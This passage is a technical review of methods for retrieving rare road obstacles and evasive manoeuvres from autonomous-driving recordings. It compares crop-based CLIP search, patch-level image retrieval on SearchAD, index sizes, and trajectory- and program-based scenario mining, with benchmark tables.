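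Replacing perfect detections with RbA lowers the score by another 29 points on SOS, 17 on WOS and 38 on CARLA-WildLife. A better detector would therefore help most on SOS and CARLA-WildLife, while on WOS better matching would help more.

### Why pixel scores were misleading on WOS

On WOS, the older entropy detector separated obstacle pixels from road pixels slightly better than RbA, with a pixel-level AUPRC of 94.92 compared with 93.76 and a false positive rate at 95% recall of 0.59% compared with 0.81%. But its search score was less than half of RbA's.

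A search system embeds one crop per detected region, whatever the region's size. Suppose a detector marks all 10,000 pixels of a dog and also 20 false specks of 30 pixels each. About 94% of the marked pixels are correct, but 20 of the 21 crops are wrong. The component-level F1, which counts regions, is only 9%. On WOS, it was 30.1% for the entropy detector and 48.5% for RbA, and these scores fit the search results much better than the pixel-level scores do.

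The entropy detector also located obstacles less precisely. The centres of its matched detections were on average 51 pixels from the true centres, compared with 17 for RbA. *Two Video Data Sets for Tracking and Retrieval* defines this distance as tracking precision (MOTP), so lower values are better. A crop that is off by 51 pixels may show only part of a dog or miss a small ball entirely.

Shoeb and colleagues computed the pixel scores within the labelled road, but they computed F1 within the road region that their software predicted. If the software misclassified a sidewalk as road, false alarms there lowered F1 but didn't affect the pixel scores.

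They report a strong correlation between F1 and search performance. The correlation holds when comparing the two detectors on the same dataset, but not across datasets. With RbA, CARLA-WildLife has the highest F1 of the three datasets, at 60.2, but the lowest search score. This may be because the search score averages over queries. If a detector missed every crow, the F1 for all obstacles together would hardly change, but the query "crow" would find none.

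### The effect of false alarms on the search

Giving the system the true road region added 12.57 points on SOS, 5.76 on WOS and 3.39 on CARLA-WildLife. On WOS, F1 rose by 25 points, so many false alarms must have disappeared without much benefit to the search. A false alarm hurts a search only if its crop resembles the query. A piece of kerb that gets past the filters will still rank low for "dog". A rubbish bin on the sidewalk is more harmful, because "trash can" is among the object types in the two real datasets, and finding one off the road does not count as a correct result.

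Removing meta classification lowered the search score by 28.15 points on SOS and 26.28 on WOS, but by only 1.53 on CARLA-WildLife. The filter still improved detection on CARLA-WildLife, where F1 fell from 60.2 to 23.0 without it. Shoeb and colleagues do not explain why the search score changed so little. The most likely reason is that false alarms were not the main problem there. Perfect detections would add 38 points, compared with 3 for a perfect road region, which suggests that the search suffered mainly from obstacles that the detector missed or cropped badly, which no filter can fix.

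Two other effects may have contributed. The simulated false alarms may look unlike canoes, crows and the other queried objects, whereas real street clutter can easily resemble a bag. Meta classification also discards some real obstacles, and recovering them may have offset some of the lost precision. Checking which crops ranked above the correct ones would settle this.

The two real datasets, SOS and WOS, are the better guide for engineers building such a system. On SOS, meta classification improved results more than switching from the entropy detector to RbA did, and on WOS it helped nearly as much as that switch.

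### Limits of the test

The three datasets together have only 90 short sequences, and nearly all the obstacles were placed by researchers or inserted by a simulator. Every sequence was made to contain an obstacle, so the results don't measure how many false matches the system would produce in an hour of uneventful driving.

Queried objects were also very common in these collections. WOS has seven object types, so if all were equally frequent, a random ranking of correctly detected crops would have an AUPRC of about 14. Suppose a search returns 80% of the dog tracks and 5% of all other tracks. Then 73% of the results are correct if one track in seven shows a dog, but fewer than 2% are correct if one in a thousand does. The published scores are therefore useful for comparing versions of the system but are a poor guide to the precision to expect from a real archive.

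The detection threshold was favourable too, because Shoeb and colleagues chose it with the help of the labels.

Each query was the name of an object that the dataset contained. Nobody tested a query with no correct answer, such as "kangaroo", although investigators will often need to know that the fleet has never encountered a particular object. The queries also did not describe an object's colour, its position or what it was doing.

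Bare class names can also be ambiguous, as Radford and colleagues found with "crane", which means both a bird and a machine. The pylons in CARLA-WildLife are traffic cones, but a text encoder may well associate the word with electricity towers. Radford and colleagues improved CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points by writing "A photo of a" before each class name. Averaging the embeddings of 80 such phrases added another 3.5 points. An engineer could do the same with phrases such as "a dog on a road" with very little extra work, because only the query changes, not the stored crops.

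### Later systems and newer encoders

dblp's *Youssef Shoeb*, a bibliography page last updated in February 2026, lists one direct successor among the lead researcher's own publications, the 2025 paper on adaptive neural networks. Its text search still uses CLIP, but adds an approximate nearest-neighbour index. The index compares a query with only part of the stored embeddings, which makes searching a large archive much faster at the risk of missing a few close matches.

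The successor also uses a smaller detector, with 31.6 million parameters to RbA's 203.7 million. In the researchers' tests, the detector's F1 was 3 points higher than RbA's on SOS and 4 points lower on WOS. They measured text search by the top-ranked matches instead of by AUPRC, so the paper doesn't show whether search improved.

Most other recent work searches whole images or video clips without first looking for unknown obstacles. For *SearchAD*, Embacher and colleagues tested models including OpenCLIP (an open reimplementation of CLIP), SigLIP 2, MetaCLIP 2 and RADIO. These models have largely replaced the original CLIP in such comparisons. The tested versions accept images 336 to 1,024 pixels wide, so they can preserve more detail than a model with a 224-pixel input.

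A higher input resolution helps little with a crop only 28 pixels wide. Pathak and colleagues found that models with higher input resolutions were generally less robust to tiny images, probably because the software has to enlarge the images more. In their tests, EVA-CLIP, MetaCLIP, CLIPA and OpenCLIP were the most robust. SigLIP did worse than one would expect from its ten billion training pairs, though they tested the first versions of SigLIP and MetaCLIP, not the current ones. The best encoder for whole frames may not be the best for distant obstacles, so engineers would do well to compare a few on labelled crops from their own cameras before choosing. Changing the encoder later means embedding every stored crop again, since embeddings from different models are not comparable, but this takes far less computation than running the detector again.

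Video encoders represent a whole clip with one embedding. *TraVEL* (Chen, Jacobson and colleagues, 2026) tested one such encoder, Qwen3-VL-Embedding, on driving videos. Before it was trained on such videos, captions were almost as similar to the wrong clips as to the right ones, and both similarities were high. Additional training separated the two much better. A clip embedding probably has the same weakness as a full-frame embedding, because a small obstacle contributes little to it. It therefore makes sense to keep using crops to find unknown obstacles, and to use clip embeddings to search for what happened around them.

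Text search also works with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. *ALOOD* (2026) describes an earlier model, LidarCLIP, that aligns a lidar encoder with CLIP's encoders so engineers can search point clouds with typed queries. This could help find obstacles in the dark, when a camera crop shows little. However, a small or flat object may return too few laser points to be recognizable.

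## Searching whole images for rare objects in large collections

A retrieval system can skip the detector and embed every recorded image, rather than index only detected obstacles. This keeps every frame searchable, but the index also has to cover all the uneventful driving.

The main test of this approach is SearchAD, which Embacher and colleagues published in June 2026.

### The SearchAD collection

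SearchAD combines 423,798 images from 11 existing driving datasets, including Cityscapes, LostAndFound, KITTI and nuScenes. Annotators drew 513,265 boxes by hand in the 344,966 images for training and validation. The researchers keep the labels for the other 78,832 images on a server that scores submissions. Each image was reviewed at least twice, and annotators had to mark every recognizable object unless at least 90% of it was hidden.

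The 90 classes fall into nine categories: animals, people, road markings, loose objects, small rideable vehicles, scenes, signs, trailers and special vehicles. They are rare but not necessarily unknown. A model trained on Cityscapes can correctly label a firefighter as a person and a fire engine as a truck, so an obstacle detector should flag neither. Many classes, such as fog, bus-lane markings and signs that warn of animals, are not obstacles. A dog counts even if it is on the sidewalk.

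SearchAD includes scenes from its source datasets without selecting them, so its rare classes stay rare. However, those datasets are not a random sample of driving. In LostAndFound, one of the sources, researchers placed the obstacles on the road, and under SearchAD's labelling rules a convincing dummy dog counts as a real one.

### Why CODA and OpenAD cannot test a search

Two earlier collections also contain rare objects from real driving. For *CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), software grouped lidar points into objects and discarded any that a segmentation network identified as background or a detector recognized as common road users. This left about 10% of the million scenes in the ONCE dataset. People reviewed these and kept 1,057, to which the researchers added 443 scenes from KITTI and nuScenes. For *OpenAD* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2024), a multimodal language model, which takes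 both images and text, picked out unusual scenes from five datasets, and 2,000 remained after manual checks.

Both collections are useful for testing object detectors, as their developers intended. They are poor tests of search because every scene contains at least one corner case. A search method that returned random images for "unusual object" would always be right in CODA, but would be right for about one in a thousand images in ONCE.

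The filters also removed some of the hardest cases. Li and colleagues deleted lidar points near the ground and ignored objects that were very small or far away, so human reviewers may never have seen flat or distant debris. They note that stricter thresholds would save more labour but lose more corner cases. Xia and colleagues relied on cameras because lidar misses things like cables and nails on the road, but the language models they tried had trouble identifying open manholes and fallen wires. If a search is tested only on the scenes the filters kept, the objects they missed don't count against it, so its measured recall is probably too high.

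Automatic labeling can also split one kind of object into several classes. OpenAD has 206 classes, and Embacher and colleagues found "Traffic cone", "Cone", "Cones" and "Construction Cone" listed separately in its preview release. If a search for "cone" correctly returned objects from all four classes, most of its results would be counted as wrong.

### Queries and R-precision

Each SearchAD class has a text query of up to three keywords and four longer descriptions, and an image query of five example pictures. The software averages the embeddings of these parts into a single query. For BLIP2, one of the models tested, averaging the text embeddings gave a mean average precision of 9.14%, compared with 6.20% when the score came from the best match with any single part.

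Besides average precision, the researchers report R-precision. If $K$ images in the collection are relevant and $r(K)$ of the first $K$ results are among them,

$$\text{R-precision} = \frac{r(K)}{K}$$

If 40 images in a collection show a wheelbarrow and 10 of the first 40 results do, R-precision is 25%. Precision and recall are equal at this rank because the number of results equals the number of relevant images, $K$. A perfect search has an R-precision of 100%, but its recall at rank 1, a common measure in image search, would be only 1/40 here. R-precision ignores results after rank $K$ and can be computed only for a labelled collection, where $K$ is known.

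### One vector, many patches or a prompted detector

OpenCLIP, SigLIP 2, MetaCLIP 2 and RADIO each represent a whole image with one vector of 1,024 numbers.

NARADIO instead stores a vector for each small patch. It divides an image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels into 4,096 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, and the image's score is the similarity of its best-matching patch. Alama, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *RayFronts* for robots that search for distant things such as water towers. They built it on RADIO, a model that learned to combine features from CLIP, DINOv2 and SAM.

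Two changes make RADIO's patches searchable by text. Like many image models, RADIO uses attention to exchange information between patches, so the vector for one patch may partly describe another part of the picture. Alama and colleagues add a bell-shaped weight around each patch in the last layer so that each patch draws mostly on its neighbours. They then convert the patch vectors with the small network that RADIO normally uses to match its whole-image vector with text, which worked better than the conversion meant for patches.

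NACLIP applies the same neighbour weighting to CLIP, but with smaller input images and only 576 patches. BLIP2 is a compromise, with 32 vectors per image.

GroundingDINO is an object detector that draws boxes around whatever matches a text prompt. The highest box score becomes the image's score. Because the model combines image and text early, engineers can store only intermediate features in advance and must repeat most of the computation for every query.

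### Results on SearchAD

None of the models in this table had any training on SearchAD. All scores are percentages on the test images:

| Model | Vectors per image | Text queries: mean average precision | Text queries: mean R-precision | Image queries: mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroundingDINO | prompted detector | 5.25 | 6.49 | 7.62 |
| OpenCLIP | 1 | 7.45 | 10.17 | 3.98 |
| SigLIP 2 | 1 | 8.57 | 11.24 | 6.04 |
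| BLIP2 | 32 | 9.14 | 11.90 | 7.95 |
| MetaCLIP 2 | 1 | 9.41 | 12.66 | 5.10 |
| RADIO | 1 | 9.49 | 11.86 | 4.34 |
| NACLIP | 576 | 9.59 | 11.92 | 6.56 |
| NARADIO | 4,096 | 14.27 | 17.91 | 8.31 |

NARADIO is clearly the best with text queries and leads in 49 of the 90 classes. The small differences between BLIP2, MetaCLIP 2, RADIO and NACLIP mean little, since their order changes on the validation images.

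The best evidence that patches help comes from comparing RADIO with NARADIO, because both use the same underlying model and input size. The score rose from 9.49% to 14.27% with patches, although the two versions may also differ in how they encode text. The gain was only about two points between OpenCLIP and NACLIP, which both accept images 336 pixels wide. Patches therefore seem most useful when the input has enough detail.

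Liu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SORCE*, found a similar advantage outside driving. They wrote descriptions of inconspicuous objects in 1,023 cluttered photographs and used a multimodal language model as the encoder. With one vector per image, the right photograph was among the first five results for 36.7% of the descriptions. Adding four vectors, made by asking the model to summarize each corner of the image separately, raised this to 45.4%. Five vectors from differently worded requests to summarize the whole image gave 36.5%, so the improvement came from covering separate regions rather than from using more vectors.

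A single class can distort the SearchAD averages. Seven of the eight text searches scored almost exactly 33.3% on deer statues. A search would get this score if the collection held three relevant images and the search ranked one first and the other two very far down. The deer statue class counts as much in the overall mean as a class with thousands of images.

### Where patches win and lose

The next table breaks down the text results by category. The second column shows the best model with one vector per image, which may differ from row to row:

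| Category | Best with one vector | NACLIP | NARADIO | GroundingDINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 9.03 | 10.10 | 14.60 | 11.87 |
| People | 11.77 | 5.21 | 9.74 | 0.59 |
| Markings | 3.91 | 7.02 | 13.23 | 1.45 |
| Loose objects | 7.51 | 7.34 | 14.11 | 9.49 |
| Rideable vehicles | 11.44 | 7.32 | 15.14 | 5.99 |
| Scenes | 23.24 | 25.95 | 15.37 | 1.76 |
| Signs | 3.50 | 1.39 | 4.12 | 0.67 |
| Trailers | 5.32 | 4.23 | 16.02 | 3.14 |
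| Special vehicles | 11.56 | 11.84 | 17.20 | 3.11 |

NARADIO leads in seven of the nine categories but does badly on scenes, scoring 15.37% compared with 25.95% for NACLIP. Almost the entire gap comes from fog, where Embacher and colleagues report 86.86% for NACLIP and 1.58% for NARADIO. Over the other seven scene classes, both average about 17.3%. Both methods use patches, so the gap does not show that patches are unsuited to whole scenes.

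NARADIO can mistake a dirty windscreen for fog. When an image's score depends on its best-matching patch, one blurred patch is enough to move the image up the ranking. But NARADIO scored 58.32% on fog when the query was a set of example images, so its patches do contain information about fog that the text query did not match.

Adding local vectors can also harm searches that depend on the whole image. Liu and colleagues embedded the four quarters of each image alongside the full image, which helped with small objects. But on COCO, whose captions describe the main content of a photograph, the share of correct images among the first five results fell from 76.6% to 59.4%. An archive with a patch index should therefore probably keep its whole-image vectors in a separate index and use that index for weather and lighting searches.

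GroundingDINO has the lowest overall score but is good at finding ordinary objects with simple names. It scored 60.69% on traffic cones and 43.25% on hydrants, the best results for both classes. On dogs it scored 29.74%, just ahead of NARADIO's 28.23%, while the best model with one vector per image scored 16.06%. It is much less reliable with unusual words. Given "rollator", a wheeled walking frame, it drew a box around a car with high confidence. Given all the long descriptions, it matched the words "the image" to the star on a Mercedes. The prompt that worked described a person walking with a rollator.

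### Small objects

Object size has a large effect on the results. BLIP2's mean average precision was 13.51% for the largest third of the objects and 1.45% for the smallest third. The benchmark leaves out images in which a relevant object covers fewer than 50 pixels, so even the lower figure excludes the tiniest debris.

Resizing removes much of the detail before the image reaches the model. Scaling a frame of 2,048 × 1,024 pixels to NACLIP's square input shrinks a typical loose object from 28 × 28 pixels to about 5 × 9 pixels, or a fifth of the area of one patch. At NARADIO's input size, the same object measures 14 × 28 pixels, or one and a half patches. This difference in size probably explains much of NARADIO's lead on loose objects.

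Liu and colleagues measured the effect of object size by cropping their photographs to about a ninth of the original area around the object. The share of descriptions for which CLIP ranked the right image in the top five rose from 33.7% to 66.7%. Cropping also removed distracting surroundings, so size may not account for all of the improvement.

### Wrong matches

Many errors are images that show something related to the query instead of the object itself. A search for medical staff returned ambulances, and for "cow", each of the eight models returned at least one traffic sign with a picture of a cow in its first five results. In NARADIO's first 50 results, the "cow" query returned more animal signs (five) than the query for animal signs did (three). The "horse" query returned ten cows and only six horses.

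Models also perform poorly when a query specifies an object's state. NARADIO's first 50 results for an open bonnet included no open bonnets, but twelve open boots and eight open doors. For an accident investigator, "dog" is therefore a more dependable query than "dog lying on the road".

A search with low average precision can still be useful. Of NARADIO's first 50 results for open boots, 44 were correct, although its average precision for that class on the test images was only 7.58%. If both figures describe the same images, hundreds of them must show an open boot, and most of those must rank far down. The search would therefore suit an engineer who needs 40 examples for a test, but not an investigator who needs every example.

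### Example images, region proposals and fine-tuning

On SearchAD, text queries did better than image queries for every model except GroundingDINO. This is the opposite of the 2025 result on SOS, where the example crops came from the searched videos. SearchAD's example crops come from the training images, which makes it a more realistic test. Image queries still matched or beat the best text search in 29 of the 90 classes. For trains, the best scores were 52.66% with images and 38.35% with text.

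The choice of examples matters too. BLIP2 scored 7.95% with five pictures the researchers chose for variety and a clear view, but averaged 5.36% with random ones.

In another experiment, Embacher and colleagues used a region proposal network, the part of an object detector that outputs boxes likely to contain an object. They used the raw boxes because a complete detector discards unfamiliar objects as background. They then embedded each box and the whole image with BLIP2. This raised the score for image queries from 7.95% to 12.46%, well above NARADIO's 8.31%. The result also supports the case for crops, since these boxes were generated automatically rather than taken from labels.

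Fine-tuning BLIP2 on SearchAD's training images raised its score from 9.14% to 12.06% for text queries and from 7.95% to 11.13% for image queries. The researchers used no bounding boxes and did not try to optimize the training settings, so further gains seem likely. However, the model was trained on the same 90 classes and descriptions later used as queries. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning can improve a company's searches for objects it has already labeled, but not that it would help find a kind of object the company has never labeled, such as a kangaroo.

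### The size of the index

The storage an index needs depends on the number of vectors per image. At two bytes per number, one vector of 1,024 numbers takes 2,048 bytes, so the whole SearchAD collection needs about 0.87 GB. NARADIO's 4,096 vectors of 1,152 numbers take 9.4 MB per image, which is more than the roughly 6.3 MB of an uncompressed two-megapixel colour image. The index for the whole collection would take about 4 TB.

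The table also shows the storage for one hour of recordings at ten frames per second. The estimate for obstacle crops assumes 512 numbers per crop and about 8,700 crops per hour. This is the rate of false alarms left after meta classification on LostAndFound, and real obstacles would add little to this number.

| Index | SearchAD collection | One recorded hour |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle crops | 0.1 GB | 9 MB |
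| One vector per image | 0.87 GB | 74 MB |
| BLIP2, 32 vectors | 21 GB | 1.8 GB |
| NACLIP, 576 vectors | 375 GB | 32 GB |
| NARADIO, 4,096 vectors | 4,000 GB | 340 GB |

For a million recorded hours, the crop index would need about 9 TB, an index with one vector per image 74 TB, and NARADIO 340,000 TB. Patch search is practical for a selected part of such an archive, but hardly for all of it without compression. The index with one vector per image is small enough to store alongside the crops, and would give reviewers a second chance to find a large obstacle that the detector missed. The results above give little reason to expect it to help much with small debris.

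### Approximate nearest-neighbour search

The simplest search compares the query with every stored vector, which gives exact results but takes longer as the archive grows. Douze, Johnson and colleagues (2024) note in *The Faiss library* that for vectors with many dimensions, the known exact shortcuts are no faster than comparing every vector. Their Faiss software therefore offers approximate methods.

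One approach is to search only part of the index. The software sorts the stored vectors into clusters. For each query, it finds the nearest cluster centres and searches only those clusters. With a million vectors in 1,000 equal clusters, searching the ten nearest clusters takes 1,000 comparisons with the centres and 10,000 with stored vectors, about 1% of the comparisons needed to check every vector. The search misses matches that lie just across the border in an unsearched cluster. Searching more clusters recovers such matches but takes longer.

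The other approach is to compress the vectors. Product quantization cuts each vector into short pieces and replaces each piece with the position of the most similar entry in a small table. If one byte replaces each piece of 16 numbers, a NARADIO vector shrinks from 2,304 bytes to 72, and the index for SearchAD from 4 TB to about 125 GB. Distances between compressed vectors are only estimates, and how much this would harm NARADIO's results is an open question.

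Embacher and colleagues measured the tradeoff for BLIP2 on the SearchAD test images:

| Search | Search time | Setup time | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2, exact | 5.55 s | 179 s | 9.14% |
| BLIP2 with a Faiss index | 0.28 s | 28 s | 8.74% |
| GroundingDINO | 21–23 hours | – | 5.25% |

The index made the search about 20 times faster and lowered the score by 0.4 percentage points, which is a good trade-off for everyday use. An investigator who must not miss a recording may prefer the exact search. If search time grows in proportion to the number of images, an exact BLIP2 search of 1,000 recorded hours would take about 42 minutes on the same hardware, which is acceptable after an accident.

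GroundingDINO processed roughly one image per second, so it cannot search an archive by itself, but it could re-rank the first 1,000 results of a faster search in about 17 minutes. Re-ranking might be worthwhile for classes such as dogs and traffic cones, although it cannot recover images that the faster search ranked below the first 1,000.

### Comparing whole-image search with crop-based search

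The crop-based system of Shoeb and colleagues scored 52.44% on SOS, and the best search on SearchAD scored 14.27%. These scores are almost no evidence of which approach is better, because correct answers are common in SOS, while a relevant image in SearchAD may be one in several thousand. The SOS results also count crops rather than whole images, as SearchAD does. A crop-based system would also fail on many SearchAD queries by design, because it should never store fog, road markings or police officers.

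A fair comparison would run both approaches on the same unfiltered recordings, with the same queries and embedding model. It would query only for objects that the driving model does not know, and count only those on the road. SearchAD's boxes do not record whether an object is on the road, so someone would have to label this. The comparison would also count obstacles that the detector missed against the crop-based system.

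The recordings would also have to be continuous video. SearchAD contains only selected frames from KITTI and nuScenes, so a tracker could not link an obstacle's distant views to its close ones, and a crop-based system would lose one of its main advantages. Video would also make it possible to report results per encounter instead of per image. Both systems should have the same limits on storage and computing time, because a patch index could otherwise score higher just by storing thousands of times as much data.

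## Searching driving logs by motion and event

A driving log records the car's speed and path as well as its camera images. If a driver swerves around a mattress, the log shows the swerve even when no detector flagged the mattress and no text query matched its picture. Engineers can therefore search for the driver's reaction first and then look at the images. This section uses one query, "car swerves around an object in its lane", to illustrate the main methods.

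Logs of human driving are a better place than logs of automated driving to look for obstacles that the perception system missed completely, because a human driver can see and react to them. When the software drives, it can react only to what its own sensors and models detected. A swerve in those logs shows that the system detected something, though it may not have recognized the object.

### Programs that read object tracks

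*RefAV* (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2026) introduces a test of such searches built from Argoverse 2, a public dataset of 1,000 driving logs, each 15 to 20 seconds long. The test contains 10,000 pairs of a log and a text query, and in about 2,000 of them the described event does not occur. A method has to determine whether the event happens, when it happens and which object is involved.

Their own method, RefProg, gives a language model the query and a list of small functions, such as "changing lanes" and "in the same lane". The model combines these into a program, which then runs on the output of an existing 3D tracker. For the swerve query, the program might work like this:

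1. Take the track of the car that made the recording.
2. Keep the moments when it accelerates sideways.
3. Of these, keep the moments when a tracked object is less than 20 m ahead in the same lane.
4. Return the car and the remaining moments.

This would also return ordinary bends with a car ahead. A swerve goes out and then back, but the list has no function for one event following another. RefProg failed on a similar request, "vehicle starting to switch lanes but then going back". Its program searched for vehicles accelerating to the left and to the right at the same moment, which is impossible.

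The main score, HOTA-Temporal, combines detection accuracy (DetA) with association accuracy (AssA), which measures whether an object keeps its identity over time. It is the average over 19 limits $\alpha$ for how closely the predicted position must match the true one:

$$\text{HOTA} = \frac{1}{19} \sum_{\alpha} \sqrt{\text{DetA}_\alpha \cdot \text{AssA}_\alpha}$$

Only the moments when the described event is happening count as correct. A method with a DetA of 0.36 and an AssA of 0.64 at every limit scores 0.48, or 48 on the usual 100-point scale.

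### Visual checks, self-repair and coarse filtering

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge*, extend this approach with functions that query a vision-language model. The software draws a tracked object's box on the full camera image and prompts the model about the object's exact type or condition, or about the road surface. In the swerve query, this could distinguish a traffic cone from a barrel in the lane.

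AutoMine also repairs its own code. It runs each program on real logs and summarizes the results, including the kinds of object returned and the share of logs with no match. If the summary looks wrong, a language model corrects the program. This helps, for example, when a program returns the obstacle instead of the swerving car. The model also corrects thresholds so strict that nothing matches, but for a rare event an empty result may be correct, and loosening the thresholds could then produce false matches.

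*SMc2f* (Chen and Greer, 2026) searches the camera images first. It divides a 15-second log into 13 overlapping windows, averages the CLIP embeddings of five frames per camera in each window, and keeps the five windows closest to the query. A language model then writes a program using ten similar, verified examples. A small network trained on matching descriptions and tracks checks whether each track the program returns fits the query.

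The CLIP filter averages still frames, which discards their order, so it can hardly recognize a swerve, though it can respond to an object visible in the lane. The final network can respond to the shape of the car's path, but the later steps cannot recover a swerve that lies outside the five chosen windows.

The table shows HOTA-Temporal scores on the Argoverse 2 task:

| Method | Test | HOTA-Temporal |
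|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity of object crops | 2025 contest | 17.2 |
| GPT-5 with the tracks and map, but no function list | 2025 contest | 37.2 |
| RefProg | 2025 contest | 50.1 |
| Winner in 2025 | 2025 contest | 53.4 |
| RefProg with perfect tracks | 2025 contest | 64.8 |
| RefProg, rerun by Chen and Greer | validation logs | 40.2 |
| SMc2f | validation logs | 53.1 |
| AutoMine (third place) | 2026 contest | 36.4 |
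| Winner in 2026 | 2026 contest | 38.5 |

Crops did badly here because a picture of one object shows neither its movement nor its surroundings. According to the code repository for *RefAV*, the 2026 contest has 600 visual events instead of 120, and every description now has both matching and non-matching logs, so the lower scores that year do not mean that the methods got worse. In tests by Cao and colleagues, a single generated program scored 22.1 without their additions and 35.0 with all of them. Better functions, including the visual ones, contributed 7.4 points and self-repair 2.5. AutoMine also came first in 2026 at identifying the moments when an event occurs, with a balanced accuracy of 77.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

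The CLIP filter accounts for 8.1 points of SMc2f's 13-point gain. With one language model, it also cut the search time for a single log from 43 seconds to 24. That is still longer than the log itself, so engineers would need to narrow down a large archive with a faster method first.

### Objects missing from the tracks

A program can use only what the tracker detected. If the tracker missed the mattress, step 3 of the swerve program finds nothing in the lane and discards the event. The program would return swerves around cones and parked cars, but not the one around the unknown object.

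Even perfect tracks would not solve this, because in the benchmark those are human labels for 30 kinds of object, including dogs, strollers and construction barrels. An object of any other kind has no track. For example, Davidson and colleagues rejected the proposed query "oncoming ambulance" because the dataset has no ambulance class. The scores above are therefore weak evidence of how well these methods would find unknown obstacles.

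AutoMine reconnects broken tracks and removes false ones, but it starts from the same tracker's output, so it cannot add an object the tracker missed. SMc2f's first filter may detect the mattress in the images, but its next step relies on the tracks.

Engineers can avoid the problem by leaving out step 3 and searching only for the car's movement. This search finds the swerve around the mattress, along with many ordinary lane changes and swerves around potholes.

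One way to shorten that list is to look for a cause of each reaction. Wu, Slieter and colleagues (2025), in *Why Braking?*, do this for braking, which they note is easy to detect although its cause is not. When the car slows down or stands still, their software looks for a tracked object on a conflicting path. It predicts both paths from the current motion and, separately, compares the areas that the car and the object actually cover over the next three seconds of the recording. A language model then describes and classifies the encounter.

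The method would need changes to handle the swerve query, because it never triggers on a car that swerves without braking. If the car avoids a stationary object, the areas the two cover don't overlap, so the conflict can show up only in the predicted paths.

To find unknown obstacles, it may be more useful to keep the reactions for which the software finds no cause. A sudden swerve with nothing tracked in the lane is a good reason to look at the images. Reviewers would still see potholes and careless driving, but would no longer see swerves around cones and parked cars. Wu and colleagues did not test this, and some reactions will probably remain hard to classify, since 36 of their 727 scenario labels on 700 logs were for relevant scenes that fitted none of the named categories.

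### Video embeddings that reflect the car's path

Embedding whole clips means that no tracker or list of functions is needed at search time. But general video models tend to match clips by scenery and miss motion. In one example from TraVEL, by Chen and colleagues, two daytime clips had a similarity of 0.42, although one car was speeding up in a left turn and the other was slowing down in a right turn. Two clips of the same left turn, one by day and one by night, had a similarity of only 0.12. After training, these similarities were 0.09 and 0.46.

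TraVEL first trains the model on driving clips with captions, then uses the recorded paths. For each pair of clips, it compares sideways displacement and speed over eight seconds, allowing the same manoeuvre to happen slightly earlier or later. Each comparison gives a distance $d$ between 0 and 1, and the reward for treating the clips as similar is

$$r = 10\left(1 - \frac{d_{\text{side}} + 2\,d_{\text{speed}}}{3}\right)$$

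If two clips differ by 0.2 in sideways displacement and 0.5 in speed, the reward is 6. For each clip, the model picks the 24 others it ranks as most similar. Training then makes the model more likely to pick those with above-average rewards and less likely to pick the rest. The paths are needed only for training, so the finished model can search using video alone.

With the smaller model, which has two billion parameters, using paths raised mean average precision by 9.8 points for acceleration and braking, from 45.9% to 55.7%. For sideways motion it rose by 4.7 points, from 31.0% to 35.7%. These gains are over training on captions alone. The results for single queries vary widely:

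| Query | No driving training | Captions | Captions and paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gently come to a stop | 14.7 | 33.7 | 53.8 |
| Slow down gently | 25.2 | 30.7 | 30.4 |
| Turn left | 16.5 | 49.7 | 63.6 |
| Left lane change | 5.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| Slightly move right in the lane | 4.6 | 4.2 | 4.7 |

Lane changes and small shifts within a lane are the movements most like a swerve, and TraVEL is poor at finding both. The eight-billion-parameter version reached 22.5% for left lane changes but only 6.8% for small shifts to the right. TraVEL would be a reasonable way to find cars that stopped for an obstacle, but for swerves, a simple rule applied to the recorded path is probably more reliable, since the log already contains the car's position.

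The path alone does not show why the car moved. Matuszka, Tamásy and Szolár (2026) found in *Multimodal Scenario Similarity Search for Autonomous Driving* that paths worked well for events such as cut-ins and turns, images worked well when appearance was informative, and using both gave the best results overall. For the swerve query, engineers could use the path to choose a few seconds of video and search those frames for an object in the lane.

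### Selecting rare scenes with multimodal models

Companies also select unusual scenes without waiting for a specific query. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo did this for a public dataset of difficult driving scenes, taken from both automated and manual driving. Waymo mostly selected scenes by applying rules to automatic labels for objects, tracks, maps and predicted movements. It also used the multimodal model Gemini to search for scenes containing particular rare objects.

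One of the 11 categories, "foreign object debris", covers animals on the road, debris in the car's path that could cause damage (such as large boxes, glass or metal), and abnormal road conditions such as flooding. It is one of the three largest categories in the dataset, along with intersections and pedestrians. A swerve around a box falls into this category if the automatic labels include the box or Gemini detects it.

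In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of driving, the automatic selection kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers accepted about 30% of these, leaving 0.03% of the original distance. This is the share that passed both filters, though Xu and colleagues treat it as the frequency of such scenes in everyday driving. The true frequency is higher if the automatic selection missed any such scenes.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) rely more heavily on a multimodal model in *nuReasoning*. They took logs that engineers at the company Motional had already filtered and split them into 30-second clips. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each clip from 1 to 10 using one front-camera image per second. The score depends mainly on how much something unusual changed the car's behaviour, and secondarily on how rare the scene is. Routine driving gets 1 or 2, and an unusual object that the car did not react to gets 3 or 4. A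 clear reaction, such as slowing down or stopping, gets at least 5, and an evasive lane change under elevated risk gets 7 or 8.

People then reviewed the clips that scored 5 or more and confirmed 81.7% of them. They did not review clips with lower scores, so this rate measures only how often the model was right about the clips it selected. The final dataset has 20,000 clips out of more than 100,000 candidates, or at most a fifth. This share is not comparable with Waymo's 0.03%, because Motional's logs had already gone through one selection.

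For the swerve query, this method has the advantage of working from the images without a track of the object. A category for obstacles and debris includes cargo, tyre pieces and branches. But at one image per second, a quick swerve around a small object may appear in only one or two images.

### Obstacles that caused no reaction

A search by reaction misses every obstacle that the car passed without reacting. Many of these are harmless, such as a bag at the edge of the lane. Others are the most important cases for safety, because the car failed to notice an object in its path. If an automated car classifies a dark wooden board as road and drives over it, its speed and path may look the same as on an empty street. A search for swerves would miss the clip, and TraVEL's training would move the clip's representation closer to those of uneventful driving.

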